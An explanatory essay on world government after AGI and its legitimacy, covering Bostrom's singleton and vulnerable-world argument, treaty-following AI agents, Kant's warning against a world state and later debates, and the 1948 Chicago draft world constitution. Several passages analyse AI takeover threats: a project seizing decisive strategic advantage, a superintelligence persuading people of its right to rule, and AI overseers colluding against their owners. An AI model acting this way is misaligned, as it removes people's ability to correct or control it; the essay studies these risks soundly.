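# World government in hopeful futures after AGI, and the question of its legitimacy

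## What a world government is and what makes one legitimate

A world government is a single political authority over all of humankind. Kings, popes, poets and philosophers have proposed versions of it since ancient times, most often as a cure for war. The idea has returned in writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Writers who describe a good future after AGI often place one authority over all of it: a federation of states, a consortium of great powers, or a superintelligence, which is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. They usually describe in some detail what this authority achieves, but say much less about how it came to rule and whether it has any right to.

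The following invented story is typical of hopeful futures after AGI. It is 2090, and a ferry pilot in Mombasa has never met anyone who fought in a war. Her mother's cancer took an afternoon to cure. Her son is studying on a station near Saturn. Ten years ago, two governments inland quarrelled over a dam, and both ordered missiles. The automated factories produced none, the governments went to arbitration, and most people heard about it only afterwards. Everyone in the story is content, but the story leaves out who programmed the factories, who agreed to that, and what would have happened to a government that insisted on getting its missiles.

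### One authority under many names

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines its subject as all humankind united under one common political authority, and the theorists it surveys disagree about which institutions this requires. For Richard Falk, a scholar of international law, the minimum is compulsory third-party settlement of disputes, complete disarmament of states, a global legislature with enforcement powers, and some central leadership. Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, requires less. His world state needs a way to reach binding decisions on the collective use of force, but it needs no single leader with the last word, and national armies, economies and local politics could all survive under it. A definition broad enough for both is an authority that can make and enforce final decisions over the whole world, whatever it is called.

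Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) describes a broader concept than world government. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Even a moral code might qualify if its followers favoured one another, could check on compliance, and so made joining advantageous for everyone else. The machine need not look like a government. Bostrom imagines one that people would hardly notice from day to day because it only enforces certain background conditions, such as security. He counts world government in the ordinary sense as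 one type of singleton, though a government of all the Earth would not be one if independent space colonies lay within reach.

A treaty can lead to the same result. Governments bound by an ordinary treaty can still break it. They interpret the text themselves, and if they decide to build a forbidden weapon, their own engineers and soldiers carry out the order. In a 2025 working paper for the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi proposed "treaty-following AI" agents, which would loyally follow their principals' instructions but refuse any action that would violate a designated treaty. *Mind The Gap* (2026) describes how such an agent would spend computing time on possible treaty problems and decide whether its plans are legal before acting.

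One such agent in one ministry is merely a cautious civil servant. But suppose every state runs its factories, laboratories and armed forces on agents of this sort, all with the same treaty. A government that orders a forbidden weapon then finds that nothing at its disposal will build it. The agents' reading of the text settles the matter, in every country at once. There is no world parliament and no world president, yet there are final decisions with enforcement behind them. If states can withdraw and replace the agents, the treaty is still a treaty. If they cannot, it is a world government for whatever subjects the text covers, and the real power lies with whoever wrote the text, trains the agents and can amend either. (All this assumes that an AI can reason reliably about legal questions, which *Mind The Gap* lists as a technical gap in the proposal.)

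### Power, belief and right

The ferry pilot's protector clearly has power. Political philosophers call power that people obey de facto authority, and most of them distinguish it from legitimacy, the right to rule. The sociologist Max Weber instead used the word legitimacy for people's belief that their rulers have this right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he traced that belief to tradition, faith in a leader or trust in legality. Weber wanted to explain why some regimes are stable, and belief is what matters for that purpose, but it doesn't establish whether the rulers deserve obedience. The pilot may sincerely believe in her protector's right to rule because a superintelligence with superhuman powers of persuasion made her believe it.

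Not everyone accepts the separation. Thomas Hobbes held that a sovereign who took power by threats ruled as rightfully as one whom people had set up by agreement, provided he kept them safe. Theories that ground authority in good results share some of that outlook. The philosopher John Simmons separates the two questions more sharply than most. He argues that showing a state is morally better than no state justifies states in general, but leaves open whether a particular state has the right to command the people in it. Likewise, proving that the world needs some final authority would not show that the government in the story has the right to be that authority.

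The missing right might come from the founding. Constituent power is the power of a people to found a political order and give it a constitution. Emmanuel Sieyès claimed it in 1789 for France's Third Estate, the commoners who were neither nobles nor clergy. Parliaments, courts and other institutions hold constituted power, and none of them constituted themselves, as Colón-Ríos, Hausteiner and colleagues note in *Constituent power and its institutions* (2021). The idea of constituent power is easy to abuse. In 1804 Napoleon claimed to be the constituent power himself, as Loughlin recalls in *On Constituent Power* (2017). For a world government, it is also unclear whether "the people" would be all humans counted singly or the existing peoples, each deciding as a body. Federations have faced this problem too. Eva Marlene Hausteiner argues that the people of a federation has several layers and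 that a founding decision must pass through more than one of them, which is a more demanding standard. Albert Einstein seems to have wanted something similar in 1946, when he called for a world constitution approved by both "governments and nations".

Consent is the more familiar test, and its two forms are easy to confuse. Actual consent is agreement that people or states have given, for example by vote or ratification. John Locke made it the condition of political power, and Simmons still does. Hypothetical consent is agreement that people would give under stated ideal conditions. Kant tests each law by whether everyone could have consented to it. Actual consent is a hard standard to meet. David Hume objected that almost all states began in violence, so a world authority without actual consent would be like most existing states in that respect. Some of Locke's followers soften the standard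 by treating residence in a country as tacit consent. This doesn't work for a world government, because a resident who objects has nowhere else to live.

People can also consent to a ruler and then find themselves at its mercy. Non-domination is freedom from anyone's unchecked power to interfere, even if the holder never uses that power. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, describes it as "not being subject to the will of another, even a benevolent other". Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies this idea to a superintelligent authority and concludes that good behaviour would not be enough. The governed need effective ways to contest what the authority does, so they must be able to tell when its interference is arbitrary. They cannot do this if they cannot understand its reasoning, and Rost doubts that better institutional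 design can solve the problem. An off switch in human hands would still help somewhat, since people can use it without following the machine's reasoning, but they would not know when to use it.

### Why authors reach for a global authority

War is the oldest reason. Dante argued in the early fourteenth century that when two equal rulers quarrel, somebody of wider jurisdiction must stand above both, and he followed the thought upward to a single monarch for the world. Einstein wanted his world government to settle conflicts between nations by judicial decision and to have sole control of offensive weapons. (Kant, who also wanted perpetual peace, feared that one power over all nations would become a "soulless despotism".)

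Technological races are a newer reason for world government. Bostrom points out that arms races are costly even when no war follows, and that a world of many independent powers may have no way to stop one. AGI raises the stakes because the winner might not need to fight to gain control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a first AGI project that moves quickly to superintelligence and gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and power large enough for its holder to dominate the world. Bostrom suggests that a singleton set up before anyone wins such a race could share the benefits more fairly than one the winner sets up afterwards.

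Bostrom cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which rival space colonists, with no singleton to restrain them, race outward and use up the resources they are racing for. Forethought lists seizing space resources and shutting everyone else out among the things a dominant project might do.

Bostrom acknowledges that a bad singleton would be harder to correct than a bad state. When a state ruins itself today, its neighbours may overtake or invade it, some of its people may emigrate, and reformers inside can point to a better example across the border. Under a bad singleton none of these correctives works, and the whole civilisation deteriorates at once. A good singleton could reduce the danger by deliberately keeping different societies going within it, but that depends on its being good to begin with.

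### The vulnerable world

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in 2019, worked out a fuller case. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His illustration is an alternative history in which a nuclear bomb takes only glass, metal and a battery. In reality it takes several kilograms of fissile material, which is hard to produce, and he puts this down to luck. The argument goes roughly like this:

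1. Technological development continues. To stop it completely, people would have to cease inventing almost everywhere, which Bostrom thinks unrealistic and, if it succeeded, a catastrophe in itself.
2. The world is in what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what the law forbids. No mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states when their security is at stake. And motives vary widely: many actors follow their own interest, while a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.
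3. At some level of technology, that condition makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.
4. So civilisation will very probably suffer devastation unless it leaves the default condition in time.

The third step is the hypothesis itself. Bostrom calls it an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He supports it with several scenarios. In "easy nukes", anyone can destroy a city, and if only one person in a million wants to, a world of eight billion contains 8,000 such people. In "safe first strike", the danger comes from governments, because whoever attacks first wins and each side knows it. In "worse global warming", billions of small, profitable acts together cause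 a catastrophe. He also allows for accidents, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet. His remedies fit this case less well, since even perfectly coordinated actors would have gone ahead with the experiment.

Changing people's motives would not be enough to remove the risk. Nobody knows how many people would have to be willing to use a given invention destructively before it caused a catastrophe. It might take one or thousands, so Bostrom spreads the odds evenly over several powers of ten. On that assumption, halving the number of willing people would remove only about 5 or 10 per cent of the risk. (Halving covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 7.5 per cent of a range of four.) Where the danger comes from people acting for ordinary gain, he guesses that less than 1 per cent of income might be enough to tempt half the world.

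That leaves two remedies, both forms of government. Preventive policing would let states intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. In Bostrom's extreme version, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. An AI screens the feed and passes anything that looks suspicious to human officers. He estimates this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Global governance would apply to states themselves, prohibiting destructive uses of the technology, inspecting for compliance, and compelling states that refuse. Some dangers call for both, because individuals can do the damage and a government may decline to police them.

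The argument makes a strong case for what would follow if technology made the world vulnerable in this way, but a weaker case that this will happen. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom does not say whether the remedies are worth their dangers, which include a despotism that no rebellion could overthrow.

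It matters more for legitimacy that Bostrom sets so few conditions on the authority. He says that the capacity to stabilise the world need not work by fully legitimate means, and that in theory one dominant superpower could impose the scheme on everyone else in a dire emergency. If one laboratory anywhere could start a pandemic that kills billions, he argues, no state may opt out, and he compares a country that refuses surveillance on privacy grounds to a failed state that shelters terrorists. He also wants the machinery ready beforehand, because the warning might come only hours or days ahead, while international agreements can take decades. His reasoning therefore leaves less room for seeking consent or accepting refusal as the danger grows.

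### Five questions for any world authority

A ratified federation and a conquering superpower could both satisfy Bostrom's argument, so telling them apart requires criteria other than whether they keep the peace.

1. Who founded it? The founder might be an assembly with a mandate, a group of governments, a company, a conqueror or a machine. This is the question of constituent power, and "humanity" is not an answer unless humanity had some way of acting.
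2. Who agreed to it? It matters whether the consent is actual or hypothetical, whether states or persons gave it, and whether anyone asked the people outside the founding group.
3. By what rule does it decide? It may count heads, weight the votes of states, apply a fixed text or defer to an AI's judgement. Where there is a text, somebody also has to interpret it.
4. Who can change or remove it? Without an answer, even a kindly authority dominates. There is also the danger of lock-in, the fixing of an institution or a set of values so firmly that later generations cannot change it. Bostrom thinks that a singleton with good enough surveillance might be stable forever.
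5. Who can refuse it? Exit is the ability of a person, people or state to leave an authority's rule or stay outside it. When one authority covers the Earth, an emigrant arrives under the same rule she left, so exit requires either a territory that the authority undertakes to leave alone or a place beyond its reach.

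## Kant's warning and the later dispute over a world state

Immanuel Kant thought that states should leave their lawless condition for the same reason individuals should, but he advised against putting one ruler over all of them. He explained why in a few sentences in two essays from the 1790s, and philosophers still disagree about exactly what he feared.

### The argument of 1793 and 1795

Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) starts from the claim that people who live side by side without common laws threaten one another even when nobody is fighting, because nothing guarantees that fighting won't start. Each person may therefore demand that the others join him under common laws. States are in much the same position, which suggests that they too should accept laws backed by force.

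Two years earlier, in the essay known as "Theory and Practice", Kant had mostly accepted this reasoning. He wrote that constant wars must eventually bring states into a common constitution, even against their will. But he allowed for an exception, in a passage central to Bo Fang's *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024). Universal peace might endanger freedom more than war does, by leading to "the most fearful despotism", as had happened more than once in states that grew too large. In that case, Kant thought, states should form a federation with no single head, under a law of nations that they have agreed on.

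In 1795 Kant described how the decline would happen. He imagines one power outgrowing the rest and absorbing them into a "universal monarchy":

1. As the government's territory grows, its laws keep losing force.
2. The government becomes a soulless despotism, which roots out "the seed of good".
3. The despotism finally sinks into anarchy.

The world would then return to the lawlessness that the union was meant to cure, but with no free states left. Kant preferred separate states, even at the risk of war, to a worldwide despotism, which he called the graveyard of freedom. He observed that every ruler would like to secure a lasting peace by ruling the whole world, but he thought differences of language and religion prevented this. He hoped peace would come instead from a balance between vigorously competing states.

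Kant did not explain how weak laws produce a despot, but his definition of despotism suggests an answer. In what Kant calls a republic, one group makes the laws and another carries them out. A despot does both, and so treats the public will as his private will. One plausible link is that a ruler whose general laws no longer work in distant provinces starts to govern those provinces by particular commands, which he makes and enforces himself.

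### A league in practice, a republic in theory

Kant preferred a league of states that would try to end all wars, whereas an ordinary treaty ends only one. The league would acquire none of the powers of a state, and its members would not submit to public laws or coercion. It would grow from one powerful and enlightened republic as other states joined. Kant later described it as a congress where governments could bring their complaints for arbitration, and which its members could dissolve at any time.

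Kant admitted that a league was second best. He wrote that, according to reason, states should give up their lawless freedom as individuals do, accept binding laws, and form a state of peoples that would eventually include everyone on Earth. But because states do not want this, he concluded that only a league was possible, as a "negative surrogate" for the "positive idea of a world republic", and that war could still break out at any moment.

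Earlier, in 1784, Kant had wanted a federation with a united power strong enough to protect even the smallest state, as Pauline Kleingeld (2006) recounts in *Kant's Theory of Peace*. His 1793 essay warns about despotism but also calls for "enforceable public laws to which each state must submit". *The Law of Nations and the Problem of Supranational Coercion in Kant* contrasts this call with the revocable league of his later work. By 1797 he had added a practical difficulty, that a very large union could no longer protect all its members, while several smaller unions would face one another in the state of nature. He concluded that humanity could only keep approaching perpetual peace without reaching it.

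Some critics accuse Kant of inconsistency, since he insisted elsewhere that what is right in theory must also hold in practice, yet in proposing a league he seems to give up the right answer because governments dislike it. Others think the league would be useless. Friedrich Gentz objected in 1800 that a free treaty lasts only until some signatory has both the will and the power to break it. Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), replies that a standing body for mediation can still prevent some wars and shorten others, and that Kant never expected it to stop them all. That is a fair defence of having a league rather than none, but it doesn't help much where a single war could destroy everyone.

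### What Kant was afraid of

Kleingeld argues that Kant objected to forcing states into a union but kept a voluntary world federation as his ideal. On her reading, Kant thought that even a bad state was an improvement for people in the state of nature, because they have no law at all. States already have internal law, and if the strongest power forces them into a union, it sets the terms and may destroy rights that their citizens had secured.

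Kleingeld does not rest the case on that risk alone, because then a just federation could rightly conquer a tyranny and free its people, which Kant also rejected. The people may want to be rid of their tyrant without wanting to join that particular federation. Kleingeld compares the policy to a state that dissolves an abusive marriage and then assigns the victim a new spouse of better character. The victim might have no complaint about the new spouse's conduct but would still object to the procedure. The French revolutionary armies met this reaction in the 1790s, when many of the peoples they had come to liberate saw them as invaders.

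Arthur Ripstein, in *Kant and the Law of War* (2021), also sees the danger in how the union would come about. According to Fang, Ripstein reads Kant's remark about soulless despotism as a rejection of colonialism.

Fang disagrees with both. Kant conceded that most states began in violence but did not conclude that they were all despotic, since despotism depends on how a government rules now. In the eighteenth century, "universal monarchy" could refer to any supreme power entitled to intervene in the affairs of all states, not just a king or a conqueror. Fang therefore looks for things that keep an ordinary state from becoming despotic and that a world state would lack, and he finds two.

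One is public participation. Kant expected reform to come from the people rather than from rulers. People would discuss laws in public, learn from doing so, and oppose unjust laws in such numbers that rulers had to give way. He called freedom of speech the sole safeguard of the people's rights. Fang argues that in a world state, the centre of power would be so distant and its laws so general that most people would not see how a law affected them and would stop paying attention. He adds that local self-government would not make up for this, because a council that can debate local matters still cannot restrain the supreme power above it. Fang cites a review of research on municipalities, which links larger size to lower participation. The finding supports his argument, but a world state would be far larger than any municipality, so the extrapolation is uncertain.

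Kant thought that rivalry between states also protects freedom. A ruler needs wealth to stay strong against his neighbours, wealth comes from commerce, and commerce needs some freedom, so even a ruler who cares nothing for liberty must leave his subjects some of it. The ruler of a world state would have no neighbours to fear and so would not have this reason to allow freedom. Fang concludes that Kant would have found even a voluntary and republican world state undesirable in practice.

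Kant's 1795 passage is about one power absorbing the others, which favours Kleingeld's reading, but in 1793 he blames states that have "grown too large", which favours Fang's. The two objections are compatible, and a world authority could fail on either count. For example, a conqueror might govern well afterwards, and a federation that every state had freely ratified might become despotic a century later.

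### Rawls, Arendt and Walzer

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls follows Kant in predicting that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire, torn by civil strife as regions and peoples tried to win their freedom. He proposes instead a society of separate peoples under shared principles, and he expects that democracies will not fight one another. Kleingeld objects that Rawls cites Kant to avoid discussing world federation, and that he cannot do this if Kant himself kept such a federation as an ideal. She is right that Kant's authority cannot settle the matter. Rawls's prediction might still be correct, but it needs evidence of its own, and the record of democracies is mixed. They have rarely if ever fought one another, but Kleingeld notes that they are no less prone to war with non-democracies than non-democracies are with each other.

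Hannah Arendt's objection would apply to a competent world government as much as to a failing one. In an essay on her teacher Karl Jaspers, reprinted in *Men in Dark Times* (1968), she argues that nobody can be a citizen of the world in the way they are a citizen of their country. For her, citizens have rights and duties within a bordered territory, limited by the rights of their fellow citizens. She thinks a single sovereign that held all the means of violence, with no other power to check it, would be a tyranny and would end political life as people have known it.

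Michael Walzer's worry is uniformity. A world government, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, would destroy the social pluralism that animates human life. Walzer's essay *Governing the Globe* (2000) arranges the possibilities along a line from a single world state to complete anarchy and favours a position well away from both ends, with stronger international bodies, regional unions and associations that cross borders. He accepts that so divided an arrangement could not guarantee peace, and he values it partly because it carries the least risk of global tyranny. A defender of world government can answer that a federation might protect different ways of life better than nation states have, since many of those suppressed their own minorities. Whether it would do so depends on who can change its rules. (Reinhold Niebuhr had a related doubt in the 1940s, that a constitution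 cannot create the community it needs.)

### The case for a world state

Support for world government revived after the Cold War, and Campbell Craig described the idea's return to mainstream scholarship on international relations in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008). Its best-known advocate in that field, Wendt, predicts a world state rather than recommending one. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), he argues that a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence will eventually come about, whether or not anyone plans it.

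Wendt sees two forces at work. The first is that individuals and groups want others to recognise them as subjects in their own right, and they keep struggling until others do. The second is anarchy among states, which lets a stronger state refuse recognition to a weaker one by attacking it. As weapons become more destructive, refusing recognition becomes more dangerous. States move from open hostility to rules of coexistence, then to settling disputes peacefully, then to defending one another, and eventually to a common authority. Any stage may last a long time, and states may slide back. Wendt argues that no earlier stage is stable, because in each one somebody still lacks secure recognition and has reason to keep struggling.

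In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Vaughn Shannon (2005) replies that death may be beyond human choice, but very little else is. The objection is a good one, because people who believe that their choices make the international order can also choose to stop short of a world state. Even if Wendt is right, inevitability would not make a world state legitimate. By his reasoning, though, a world empire that treated its subjects as inferiors would not be the stable end he predicts, because they would keep struggling for recognition, unless the empire had some way to make their struggle hopeless.

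Luis Cabrera's *Political Theory of Global Justice* (2004) argues that governments will go on favouring their own citizens, to whom they answer, so duties to poor people abroad will remain unmet unless institutions above the state can enforce them. He wants these institutions to be democratic and to grow by stages, with the European Union as a partial model. Attila Tanyi's *Introduction* to the debate groups him with Torbjörn Tännsjö as philosophers who consider a world state the only adequate answer to dangers such as climate change and nuclear war. Their position also allows a reply to the charge of despotism. A farmer whose harvest depends on other countries' emissions is already subject to governments she cannot vote out, and a world parliament would at least give her a representative.

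In *Bounding Power* (2007), Daniel Deudney rejects the choice between anarchy and a ruler. He draws on a republican tradition that treats both as dangerous, since people can lose their security to a neighbour or to their own government. In his account, how much anarchy people can tolerate depends on how easily they can destroy one another. Before long-range weapons, oceans and distance provided some of the protection that people otherwise need from a government. Nuclear weapons ended that, so states now need to bind themselves together through mutual restraints. Each state would give up the ability to attack quickly, all would take part in inspections, and no central authority would acquire the weapons that the members had given up. His model is the early United States, where the states kept their militias and the federal government had a small army.

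Of these proposals, Deudney's addresses Kant's fear most directly, because it makes nobody a universal monarch. But mutual restraint works only while the parties are strong enough to restrain one another, and the American arrangement he admires broke down in civil war in 1861.

### Kant's premises under a superintelligent government

Suppose the authority in the ferry pilot's world is a superintelligence that runs the courts, factories and police everywhere. Nobody has experience of such a government, so the test can only show which of Kant's reasons would still apply.

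Kant's first premise, that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, would probably fail in a world with superintelligence. In 1795 an order to a distant province might spend months at sea, and the officials who received it could often do as they liked. A superintelligence could work in every district at once, apply the same rule in Mombasa and Lima, and notice violations as they happened. Fang accepts that technology can solve the problem of governing effectively over large distances.

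Kant's argument that weak laws lead to despotism no longer applies if a world state can enforce its laws, but he had another argument that does not depend on size. In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), he argues that a human being needs a master, because he will misuse his freedom if nobody stops him. The only available masters are human, so each master needs a master too. Kant says that nothing perfectly straight can be built from such crooked wood. A machine might escape this problem if it had no vanity, family or appetite for power, but people would have built and trained it. If they could still direct it, the highest master would be human, and if they could not, everyone's freedom would depend on how well they had built and trained it.

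Kant would object even to rule by a perfectly kind machine. In "Theory and Practice" he considers a paternal government, under which subjects wait like children for the ruler to decide how they should be happy and depend on his kindness to make them so. He calls this the greatest despotism imaginable, even if no one suffers under it, because the subjects have no rights against the ruler. Many hopeful stories about life after AGI closely fit this description.

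Kant also did not think that superior ability confers a right to rule. In a footnote in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, he imagines the most exalted being in the world apart from God, "a great Aeon". He writes that if I do my duty in my position, as the Aeon does in its own, there is no reason why I should only have to obey while it has the right to command. He exempts God because the concept of duty does not apply to God. His argument would cover a superintelligence, which would be at most an Aeon.

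In another footnote, Kant attacks Alexander Pope's line that whatever government is best administered is best. Titus and Marcus Aurelius ruled Rome well, but they were succeeded by Domitian and Commodus, even though both heirs were known to be unfit. Kant concludes that good rulers prove nothing about the constitution. A governing superintelligence would also raise the problem of succession, because someone or something would have to decide on each update, retraining and replacement model. Even if one system governed excellently for eighty years, that would not show that the procedure for choosing the next one was sound.

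The premise about the seed of good, as Fang interprets it, looks stronger under a superintelligence than it did in Kant's time. Fang doubts that inconvenience keeps people from participating. They need a motive, and the ferry pilot has even less of one if the government already runs everything well. An AI assistant could make participation easier by explaining how a global shipping law would affect her route and helping her object, but governments have more reason than individuals to use new tools.

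Her objection would also carry less weight. Public criticism can restrain a human ruler because he needs his critics to pay taxes and serve in his army, and he has to consider that they might stop. A government with automated factories and police does not depend on people in this way, so even a well-informed and united public might have nothing to withhold.

Kant thought rivalry between states gave rulers a reason to leave people free. A world state would have no rivals, so it would lack that reason. Under human administration it would still need productive subjects, who on Kant's view of commerce would need some freedom, but this second reason would also disappear once machines produced the wealth.

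The last step in Kant's warning is that the despotism collapses into anarchy. The collapse is terrible, but it gives people a chance to begin again. If Kant's account of the collapse depends on laws losing their force, then a superintelligence that keeps laws effective would also prevent the collapse. His first premise, that laws lose their force, would fail together with his last, and the despotism would endure.

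The economist Bryan Caplan had examined how such a regime might endure in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He observed that popular revolt had rarely ended totalitarian governments. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war, while the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed after their founding leaders died and their successors lost faith in the system, partly because they could see that other countries were richer and freer. A world government would face no such outside pressure, as Bostrom noted of a bad singleton. Succession would remain a weak point, except under a superintelligent administrator, which would not need to die. Caplan thought that technology might reduce this weakness by extending leaders' lives or by improving surveillance and the selection of loyal followers.

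Caplan guessed, without a model, that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He lowered this estimate to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if the number fell to one. The difference shows how much of the danger he attributed to unification itself rather than to technology.

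### What a defender can reply

A defender of a world state can point out that Kant wrote only that universal peace may lead to despotism. Fang reads this as meaning that a world state would run a greater risk of despotism, but would not be despotic by nature. Caplan's estimate also leaves a 75 per cent chance of avoiding a totalitarian millennium even with a single country. The design of the government therefore matters. An elected world assembly could make the laws and leave only their execution to the superintelligence. This would be a republic in Kant's sense, at least in form, if the assembly could really overrule and replace its executive. Rost's difficulty would still apply, since the members would have to judge the work of something they could not follow.

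Deudney's restraints suggest a different design, with several AI systems that answer to different states and monitor one another. Kant relied on a similar principle when he claimed that even a nation of intelligent devils could set up a state, because a good constitution turns selfish forces against each other until they cancel out. Under this design, nobody would have to prove that any one system was benevolent. But the systems would need to be roughly equal and to remain opponents. Those built by one company, or by several companies with similar methods, might share the same faults or find it easier to cooperate with each other than with their owners. States might also keep a right to secede, though this would be of little use if the union owned the systems they needed for independence.

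The hardest objection for Kant's followers is that rejecting a world state could lead to extinction, which would outlast any despotism. Kant himself warned that a war of extermination would bring perpetual peace only "over the great graveyard of humanity". If only a world authority could prevent such a war, a defender could accept Caplan's 25 per cent estimate and still prefer to risk despotism. That argument also assumes that no league or system of mutual restraint would be enough. Even if Bostrom's case for global governance is sound, it requires only that somebody can reliably stop the most destructive acts, not that one administrator run everything else.

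## A world constitution written out in full: the Chicago draft of 1948

After the Second World War, a committee of scholars, many of them at the University of Chicago, drafted a constitution for a world state. Kant and most of his successors had argued about such a state without drafting its constitution. Robert Hutchins, the university's chancellor, was the committee's president, and the Italian-born writer G. A. Borgese was its secretary. *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues, 1948) specified how voters would choose a world government, who would command its forces, and how a citizen or a state could take it to court.

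### After Hiroshima

The members planned the committee in September 1945, the month after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, and worked on the text until July 1947. Their university had helped make the bomb possible. In his history of the committee in *Philosophy in Action*, Bravo (2009) notes that Enrico Fermi's reactor, the world's first, was running under the university's football field by December 1942.

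Governments had signed the United Nations Charter in June 1945, before most people knew about the atomic bomb. *Problem of World Government*, an editorial in a law journal, asked whether the new organisation was out of date before it existed. The economist Rexford Tugwell, a member of the committee, had no doubt that it was. In a discussion that The Great Ideas reprinted as *The Making of World Government* (2023), he described the United Nations as "simply periodic meetings among entirely sovereign nations". He thought the bomb would be safe only in the hands of a real government.

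Many Americans agreed with him. In June 1949 the socialist writer Hal Draper counted about eight organised groups in the United States that favoured world government. The largest was the United World Federalists, led by Cord Meyer. The groups disagreed about how much such a government should do. In a March 1948 lecture, Thomas Finletter distinguished "full" world government, with all the powers of a centralised state such as France, from a more limited kind. The United World Federalists wanted a world government with only enough power to prevent war.

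The Chicago committee wanted much more, because its members believed that peace depended on justice. In their federal republic, the states would keep all powers that the constitution did not delegate. But the world government would levy taxes, issue money, regulate commerce, approve migration laws and help poor states pay for schools and pensions.

### The institutions

| Body | Members | Who chooses them | Term |
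|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Convention | One delegate per million people | Voters | Meets for thirty days every third year |
| Council | 99 | The Convention | Three years |
| President | One | The Convention | Six years, once only |
| Grand Tribunal | 60 justices | The President, unless two-thirds of the Council object | Fifteen years, normally once |
| Supreme Court | Seven | The Tribunal elects five; the President and the Council's chairman sit by right | Six years for the elected five |
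| Chamber of Guardians | Seven with votes | The Council and the Tribunal elect six councillors; the President presides | Three years for the elected six |
| Tribune of the People | One | The Convention | Three years, once only |

Voters would directly elect only the Convention, which would have had about 2,400 delegates at the 1948 population. A state with 100,000 to a million people would have one delegate, and a smaller state would vote together with a neighbour. Delegates would normally vote as individuals, not as national blocs.

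The Convention would divide into nine electoral colleges, one for each region of "kindred nations and cultures". Each college would nominate up to three people for President, from anywhere in the world. The whole Convention would narrow these names to three and elect one of them by a two-thirds majority. If three ballots produced no winner, it would drop the candidate with the fewest votes and choose between the other two by simple majority.

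Each college would nominate 27 people from its own region for the Council, and the whole Convention would choose nine from each list, so delegates from other regions would help decide which nominees took office. Organisations active in more than three regions would nominate candidates for the remaining 18 seats. Although representation in the Convention depended on population, every region would have the same number of regional seats in the Council. China, Korea and Japan together would have nine, as would the United States with its associates.

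The President could propose and veto laws, appoint the justices, preside over both high courts, pardon offenders and chair the body that controlled the army. Overriding his veto would require a two-thirds majority in the Council and then a majority of the Grand Tribunal, whose members he or his predecessors would have appointed. So many powers in one office come close to despotism as Kant defined it. The draft relies on other limits: a single term, a rule that successive presidents come from different regions, and impeachment by three-quarters of both the Council and the Tribunal.

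Each state would keep a militia, but the Guardians would limit its size and weapons. All forces and arms production above those limits would belong to the World Government. Serving officers could not become Guardians, which would put civilians in charge, but the Guardians could keep their technical and strategic decisions secret, and those decisions would be final. A Guardian would lose his seat if his region was in revolt, or if most of the Chamber expected it to revolt soon, unless the other Guardians unanimously let him stay. A region could therefore lose its Guardian just when the others might use force against it.

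In an emergency that threatened the republic, the Guardians could propose suspending freedom of speech, assembly and travel. The suspension would need the approval of two-thirds of the Council and two-thirds of the Tribunal, and it would lapse after six months unless the same majorities renewed it. The bans on discrimination, forced labour and unfair trials would stay in force throughout.

### How a small nation could contest a world law

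The drafters created the Tribune of the People as "a spokesman for the minorities", who would defend individuals and groups against the World Government and their own states. The office would go to the runner-up in a secret ballot of the Convention, presumably so that the majority could not fill it.

A disciplined majority could defeat this rule. If a majority of sixty split its votes 31 to 29 between two candidates, the minority's candidate would come first, and one of the majority's would come second and win the office. Against a smaller minority, a majority of seventy could split its votes 36 to 34 and take both of the top places. The secret ballot would make such a plan hard to organise but not impossible.

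Suppose the Tribune is independent, and the Council passes a law that reserves the minerals of a stretch of seabed for a consortium of industrial states. An island country of 400,000 people nearby objects. It would have the following options:

1. It could oppose the law beforehand, though with one delegate in 2,400 and perhaps nobody on the Council. A House of Nationalities and States would exist to protect local autonomy, but with only consultative or preparatory powers.
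2. It could challenge the law in court, beginning in a lower court and rising to the Grand Tribunal. Disputes between a state and the World Government would normally go to one of the Tribunal's five benches, and constitutional questions to another. If the Tribune took up the country's case, the constitutional bench would hear it. Every region would have at least one justice on each bench.
3. It could argue that the law breaks Article 28, which forbids coalitions of vested interests from denying any state equal access to raw materials. If the Tribunal agreed that the conflict was evident, it could recommend that the Supreme Court declare the law void.
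4. If the bench ruled against it, the country could appeal to the Supreme Court. The Court could decline to hear the country but would have to review the case if the Tribune demanded it. It could then annul the ruling and send the case back to the same bench or to another.
5. If all this failed, the country would have to obey or seek an amendment. The constitution would forbid it to use force against other states, and it would have only the militia that the Guardians allowed.

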